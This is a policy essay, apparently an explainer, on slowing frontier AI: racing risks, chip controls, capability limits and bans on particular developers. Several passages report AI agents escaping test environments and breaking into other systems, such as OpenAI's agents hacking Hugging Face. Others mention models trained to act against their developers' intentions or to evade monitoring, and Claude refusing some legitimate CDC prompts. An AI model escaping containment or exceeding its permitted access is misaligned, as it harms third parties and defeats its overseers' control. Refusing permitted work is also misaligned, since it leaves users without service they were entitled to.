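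The spending figure overstates the cost of a halt. Much of the money buys imported chips and equipment, so American output would fall by less than the cut in spending. Companies would also still need data centres to run existing models for customers. But they are building many of those centres in the expectation of better models, so a long pause would leave some lenders and shareholders with heavy losses.

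A fall in share prices is a poor guide to whether slowing down is wise. Prices reflect the profits investors expect, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company responsible. The investment argument also grows stronger every year that spending rises, regardless of how the danger changes. Anyone who accepts it as decisive now would find it even harder to support a pause later, when there might be better evidence that one was needed.

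### Racing as a danger in itself

On each of these premises, falling behind is the main danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to stay ahead is dangerous too, because a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win an AI race, and it may not be the United States. By sprinting, the United States could also push China into a race it has not yet joined.

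War could start because armed forces in a hurry hand more decisions to AI, perhaps even decisions about nuclear launch, and leave people less time to think in a crisis. It could also start from fear, if a government thought its rival was about to gain permanent superiority and attacked first. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can only guess at the strength of its AI, so both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack unlikely for now, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the more power the winner stood to gain, the more reason the loser would have to prevent it by force, and that reason would be strong if, as Bessent believes, nothing else would matter after a defeat.

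The danger of losing control of AI is the hardest to reconcile with the argument from national advantage. Powerful AI is quicker to build without making it safe, so a race rewards developers who neglect safety. It also takes time and money from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together. The least cautious competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. Being ahead does not protect a country from its own systems. OpenAI was among the world's leading developers in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

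Whether racing is worth the risk depends partly on values. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that racing raises the United States' chance of building superintelligence before China from 50% to 80%, but also raises from 10% to 30% the chance that whoever builds it loses control of it.

| | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States builds it and keeps control | 45% | 56% |
| China builds it and keeps control | 45% | 14% |
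| Nobody has control | 10% | 30% |

Racing raises America's chance of a controlled victory by 11 percentage points but triples the chance that nobody is in control. If American control is valued at 1 and a loss of control at 0, racing is the better choice only for someone who values Chinese control below about 0.35. That includes someone who thinks living under Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as losing control, but not someone who thinks it would be bad but far better than extinction. Different probabilities would move this threshold, and nobody knows the true ones.

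### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to compete. He said a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it at the most dangerous stage by doing extra safety work, which a country level with its rivals would have no time for. The lead would also let the country negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

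Rendall and colleagues question several steps in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its terms without unacceptable losses. The US government would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

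Using a lead to make time for safety work is still a sound idea, within limits. A country nine months ahead can do at most nine months of extra safety work before its rival catches up, and less if it wants to stay ahead. This requires a willingness to give up some of the lead, as Amodei's proposals would. A government that treats any loss of ground to China as unacceptable could not use its lead this way, however large the lead was.

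Rendall and colleagues also do not call for the United States to stop alone. They think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any lasting restriction difficult. They put more hope in safety research, including research that one country does alone and then gives away, since no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could likewise publish its AI safety methods without slowing its own AI development, but a rival in a hurry might not take the time to use them.

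## The case for controls by an alliance

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. Supporters of allied controls hope to make the lead last longer by having friendly countries slow their own AI companies together and deny rivals the chips and chipmaking machines they would need to catch up. As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and halves its speed. If China carries on as before, it catches up in 18 months. If a shortage of chips cuts China's speed by a quarter, catching up takes 36 months. This is why supporters see limits at home and export controls as one policy.

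Allies matter because they supply chips and the equipment to make them. They add little to the slowdown itself, since almost all frontier companies are American. The controls depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, Japanese makers of chipmaking machines, and South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If any of them sold freely to China, American controls would cost American companies business and achieve much less.

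### Amodei's plan

The plan Amodei published in September would first place outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. They would examine the company's finished models and how it trains them, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its promises. Without them, nobody could tell who was keeping to an agreed pace. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they can verify. Amodei does not insist on this order.

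He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Today's models are strong enough for that, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. They would depend on the industry if its funders paid them well, but would soon apply for engineering jobs if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them.

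Amodei's November essay answers the first of these objections by asking Congress to make the evaluators compulsory. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his view that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, since one company's defection could put the public at risk. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release or even an internal training run. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it would not shield a company from lawsuits.

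The fourth principle, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, is the most concrete. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates what such steps would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

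| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimates the effect of Anthropic's postponed training run at two or three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are midpoints of very wide ranges and are based on the assumption that companies apply the wait to every improvement.

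The fifth principle is to pace the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because people could argue endlessly about whether a model is safe enough.

They disagree more deeply about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he relies mainly on what democracies can do themselves. Lifland thinks that many years of slower progress are necessary and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. In his view, the United States should pause at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and negotiate a joint slowdown, with allied controls as the fallback if China refused. If Lifland is right about the time needed, better export controls cannot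 make Amodei's plan work, because no plausible shortage of chips would extend a lead of months to many years.

### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they passed each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary on the post with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That worry is fair as long as nobody has said who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

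Any shared limit needs a measure that every company can apply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by guessing the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss over a long text. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

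Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements even though they help competitors see where it stands. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in kind on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three faults with using it to set a limit.

Perplexity does not measure what models learn after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model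 first.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat very easily, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

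In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of the first fault. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about half as fast as it has for the best open-weight models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a large effect for a pacing policy. But companies under a cap would move staff and compute into reinforcement learning, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

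Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the limit without using them, so capability could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still favour the proposal if a competent outsider enforces it, because companies could amend a flawed standard once it was in place.

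### Why companies may need government cover

American law makes agreements of this kind risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and the courts treat a pact to limit output much like one to fix prices. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay better models, their customers could argue in court that the companies had agreed to limit output and, if they won, collect three times their losses.

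Good intentions may not protect firms from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to hold back a technology can also be illegal in itself. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and they settled.

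Antitrust law still leaves companies some options. Any company can slow down by itself, and competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows them all. Such a law would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same legal limit have not made an agreement with one another. Congress could instead exempt agreements about safety, but companies could abuse the exemption. Those allowed to discuss when to release models can start discussing prices, and slower releases would save them all money. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". An American exemption also would not bind the European Commission, so an alliance would need matching rules in each place where the companies compete.

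### Chip controls from 2019 to 2026

Governments have much more experience with the other half of the policy. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), controls on chipmaking equipment for China began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld a licence to export ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips or the tools to make them, including many chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just under the limits. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia followed it with a weaker chip, the H20. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which surprised the industry at the end of 2024.

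The allies moved more slowly. The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's licensing rules for 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch rules for ASML's next-best machines followed in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up on equipment, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. In December 2024 the United States added the fast memory used in AI chips to its controls.

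The Biden administration's last step was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, capped sales of AI chips to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to China. The caps were meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries, but they also put friendly countries, including several members of the European Union, in a lower class than the 18 allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

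Policy on direct sales to China then changed direction twice. In April 2025 the administration required licences for sales of the H20, and in July it said it would grant them. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration called this "a strategic misstep". In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Under the January 2026 rule that put this into effect, officials consider each application separately, and China may receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do.

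Several bills in Congress would tighten the system again. American Action Forum lists four:

- The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the same controls on chipmaking equipment as the United States.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a means of confirming where they are.
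- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that customers rent over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026.

In early December, Mowshowitz listed the first three as Amodei's requests to Congress, apparently for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Amodei was also still asking for a block on remote access.

### What the controls have achieved

Anthropic has argued for chip controls more persistently than any other AI company. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, so independent figures are more useful than its testimony.

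China seems to have much less compute than the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI surveyed the world's AI supercomputers in early 2025 and found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have reason to hide theirs. Some of the difference would exist without controls, because American companies spend more. But DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

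China has obtained chips in four ways. Legal purchase has probably been the largest source. Analysts think Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024. Smugglers also supplied chips, though little is known about how many. CNAS researchers estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips that year, with a middle figure of 140,000. Feith (2026) told senators in June that recent news pointed to "vast quantities" of the most advanced American technology getting through.

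Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which breaks no export rule if the chips never enter China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai company was to use them.

Domestic production is the fourth source. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even that figure overstates what Chinese factories can make, since Huawei had earlier obtained about two million chip components from TSMC through a front company. Shortages of fast memory and of the best chip-printing machines limit production. But China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and foreign engineers still service many of the machines it bought before the rules took effect.

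The controls have made compute scarce and expensive in China, but Chinese developers still follow close behind the frontier. This is partly because chips are only one way to catch up. Developers can also use published methods or distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Amodei's plan therefore includes measures against distillation. Enforcement has also been weak. CNAS (2025) describes the bureau responsible as chronically short of staff and money, and as punishing violations after the fact instead of closing known routes. Strict controls might do more than these leaky and often changing ones have done. The Cold War offers some evidence on whether the allies would keep strict controls in place.

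### CoCom

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members when it dissolved in 1994. The members were not bound by a treaty. They agreed unanimously on lists of goods, and each country enforced the lists under its own laws.

This made the least careful member the easiest source of supply. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines under false descriptions, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. American officials believed that the machines helped to make quieter propellers for Soviet submarines. The order was worth about $17 million, far less than the cost of finding quieter submarines.

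Members also disagreed about who should give up trade. During the Korean War they placed tighter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the Chinese market, dropped the extra limits in 1957, and most other members soon did the same. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. Soviet computing did stay years behind, though central planning was partly to blame.

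An alliance against Chinese AI could concentrate on a few products from a few companies, which would make its task easier than controlling trade with the Soviet Union. But it would also have to restrict a much more important customer. China bought over 40% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024 and provided more than a third of ASML's sales, whereas the Soviet Union was a minor customer. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would give up much of their income from China to protect a lead that belongs almost entirely to American AI companies. Their governments could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a say in how fast those companies advance. They could also ask why their toolmakers should forgo sales to China while Washington takes a share of Nvidia's sales there.

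### China's reply

The Chinese government regards the plan as containment. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan notes that the ministry treated a company executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang of Fudan University says in the state-run Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

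These are official or officially approved views, but the description is largely accurate. Amodei openly wants to keep China behind, because he expects its government to take greater risks with AI and to use it to dominate others.

The more practical objection is that controls make a later agreement harder. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make it harder for other countries to cut off its supply or count its chips. Controls also strengthen the suspicion among Chinese commentators that American calls for a slowdown are a trick. According to a report cited in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), fear of falling permanently behind might even lead Beijing to act against Taiwan.

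Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that supporting export controls and fearing a race "aren't really opposed". He worries about a race between two evenly matched countries, because each would have the most to gain from a small advantage. There is some precedent for combining controls with cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms control treaties in 1972 and 1987, while CoCom's export controls were in full operation. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents despite the chip controls. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the two governments can define urgent safety concerns and share research while competing.

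Controls could help bring about an agreement if the allies offered to relax them in exchange for a slowdown that inspectors could verify. But Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would have to accept both a slowdown and a continued shortage of chips. An offer to sell chips under inspection would give China more reason to agree. The offer would be most valuable now, while Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, and would become less valuable as their output grows.

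## The case for banning particular firms and their models

A government can act against a single company without a treaty or the help of allies, often under existing laws. It also doesn't have to define a dangerous level of AI, the hardest problem in the Sanders-Casar bill, because an order against DeepSeek covers whatever DeepSeek makes, however capable it is.

Orders against five or six companies would cover most frontier AI development. A government can also target only the company responsible for an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a government with the right powers could have suspended OpenAI's work on agents until the company fixed its monitoring, while letting more careful developers continue. That would have given other developers a strong reason to keep their own agents contained.

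Italy did something similar over privacy in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. But those demands were specific and easy to meet, and nobody asked OpenAI to slow its research.

### What a ban can take away

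| Measure | What the company loses | What it can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Sales to public agencies and sometimes to their contractors | Sell to everyone else and train new models | The US order against DeepSeek |
| Denial of supplies | American chips and other technology, unless Washington grants a licence | Train on the chips it has or can get elsewhere | Zhipu's place on the US Entity List |
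| Removal from a market | All customers in one territory | Sell elsewhere and train new models | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| Suspension or dissolution after an offence | The right to operate, for a time or for good | Very little in that country | The penalty in the Sanders-Casar bill |

Only suspending or dissolving an AI company would directly stop its development work, and the US government has no ready power to do either on the grounds that the company's models are dangerous. It can suspend a contractor for misconduct, but that ends only the contractor's government work.

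Denying a developer supplies can slow its work. Exporters need a licence to send American goods covered by the rules to foreign organisations on the US Entity List. The Commerce Department added the Chinese developer Zhipu to the list in January 2025. By September 2026 Zhipu had still produced the open-weight model that NIST, the US standards agency, identified as most capable of cyberattacks. The listing may have delayed Zhipu by restricting its access to American chips, but it did not stop the company from building a leading model.

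### The ban on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued its order against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products at once and remove any they already had, along with products that other suppliers had built on its models. An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days if it had a "compelling justification", such as work it could not otherwise do.

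The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council of officials from several departments studies a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the government first used this power in 2025 and that a supplier has little recourse once excluded.

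Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Orders under the Act can apply to private companies that work for the government, but generally not to other companies. Several American states had already removed DeepSeek from their own devices in early 2025, and South Korea restricted it on government computers that February.

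DHS was mainly concerned that prompts typed by American officials could end up with Chinese intelligence, because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to private companies' systems. This is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app and website. But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and an agency that ran them on its own machines would send nothing to China. DHS's only objection to that use was its warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". None of these reasons concerns how capable the models are.

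China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Neither the ministry's spokesperson nor the order mentioned slowing AI.

The Trump administration has considered going much further. In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within hours led a public ranking of models for website coding, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The release revived attempts inside the administration to effectively ban foreign open-weight models, according to an Axios report relayed by the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models in the summer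 of 2025, under its power to protect supply chains, but officials worried about innovation blocked them. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" than an outright ban: purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. The DeepSeek order fits that description. *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) reports that experts think the order may also influence private buyers.

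### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Trump administration has also acted against an American developer, in a dispute over how the government may use its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events.

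Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Formal letters dated 3 March designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

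It needed two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts have since disagreed.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked by a court in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Blocked by the same court |
| Designation under a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Struck down by the same court on 27 August |
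| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld by an appeals court in Washington on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but the wider bans are not in force. Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed the White House accord with Trump.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, one of the free-speech concerns with banning particular firms. She also held that Hegseth had misused the defence law, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after the two posts. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic gave evidence, which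 the government did not rebut, that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth could reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

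The majority's fear has some basis, even without sabotage. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Thayer (2026) defends the designation on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. But these concerns are mainly a reason not to buy Claude, as Anthropic's side told the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They do not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

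Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had specified the threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

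This case is a warning to anyone who wants to use firm-specific bans to make AI safer. If a government can ban a company without defining what counts as dangerous, the company has no standard to meet, and an administration can use the power against a developer for being too cautious. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to give in to the government.

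Bans also have less of a speed advantage when the target is an American company. DeepSeek could do little about the order against it, but Anthropic went to court within days and won a preliminary ruling by 26 March. Most frontier developers are American companies with the money to do the same.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act applies the same rules to every large developer, but the Commission enforces them against one company at a time. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act's higher maximum fine of 7% applies to practices it prohibits.

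The Commission would normally work up to a ban in stages. It can demand documents, then have experts examine the model. If the experts find a serious risk to Europe as a whole, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer binding commitments instead. This process takes longer than a post by the president, but the company knows what it has to fix.

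The first serious test may come soon, because the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked into other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models.

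The Act largely exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. OpenAI had no plans to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the Commission could not remove it from the market. The Commission could answer that both companies sell other models in Europe and must manage serious risks throughout those models' lives. The investigations also raise the question of how far European law applies to laboratories in California.

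### Chinese models in American companies

The most detailed official argument for acting against Chinese developers comes from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees began investigating in April. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with agencies and academics.

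The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American models. Much of that use is hard to trace, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They also concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. Evidence from three companies is enough to show why well-run businesses choose Chinese models, but not how common those models are.

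The committees' most serious accusation is that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which the developer of a weaker model sends a stronger one a very large number of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more likely, using the same loss as in pretraining. That developer gets the results of expensive trial and error without repeating it, but still needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it.

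American companies' terms forbid rivals from doing this. The committees say Chinese developers got round the terms with fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hid where the requests came from. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny quotes the agencies' estimate of "billions of tokens" (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024. Beijing rejects such claims.

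Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a small set of excellent answers late in training can teach a model far more than the same quantity of ordinary web text, so the share of tokens is a poor measure of the share of ability. Kimi K3's lead over Claude Fable 5 in a coding ranking is better evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy, since a model trained only to imitate another would normally end up somewhat worse. Neither fact shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying.

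The committees' recommendations have five aims: build an American alternative, find out which models organisations are running, share information about threats and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. Several of these would do more to curb distillation than a ban on using DeepSeek. A developer in Hangzhou can query American models through false accounts even if American agencies stop using its products. To stop that, American companies would have to check who their customers are and tell one another what suspicious traffic looks like.

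### Published weights, substitutes and continued development

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it, because copies remain on thousands of machines in many countries. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare the problem to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Inspectors could physically locate that equipment, which is harder to do with copies of a model. The two committees also say that a user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

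A ban could still limit who runs the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 trillion bytes, more than the combined memory of 17 H100 chips. Few people own such hardware, so most users rent it from a cloud company or pay someone else to run the model. A government could forbid cloud companies on its territory from offering a named model, which would be much easier to enforce than a ban on downloads. Such a rule would not cover hosts abroad or smaller models that developers distil from the large one.

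The people most likely to use a banned model to cause harm are also the least likely to obey the ban. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attackers used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year and a half earlier. That protected officials' data, but it could not stop criminals from using the model elsewhere.

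Law-abiding users of a banned model can switch to another. An agency that gives up DeepSeek may choose an American model, but a private company looking for a cheap open-weight model could turn to Moonshot or Alibaba, and the government would then have to extend a ban on DeepSeek to those firms too. The Pentagon had no trouble finding another supplier in February. Hegseth had told Anthropic beforehand that he had many vendors to choose from.

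Losing customers does not necessarily slow a company's research. On 7 April, five weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Federal agencies were soon discussing how to use it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and a long enough ban might have reduced what it could spend on compute. Losing customers would put less financial pressure on companies such as DeepSeek, which let people use their models mostly for free. China's leading developers can also bear heavy losses because they have state investment and subsidised compute.

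### Safety, security or industrial policy

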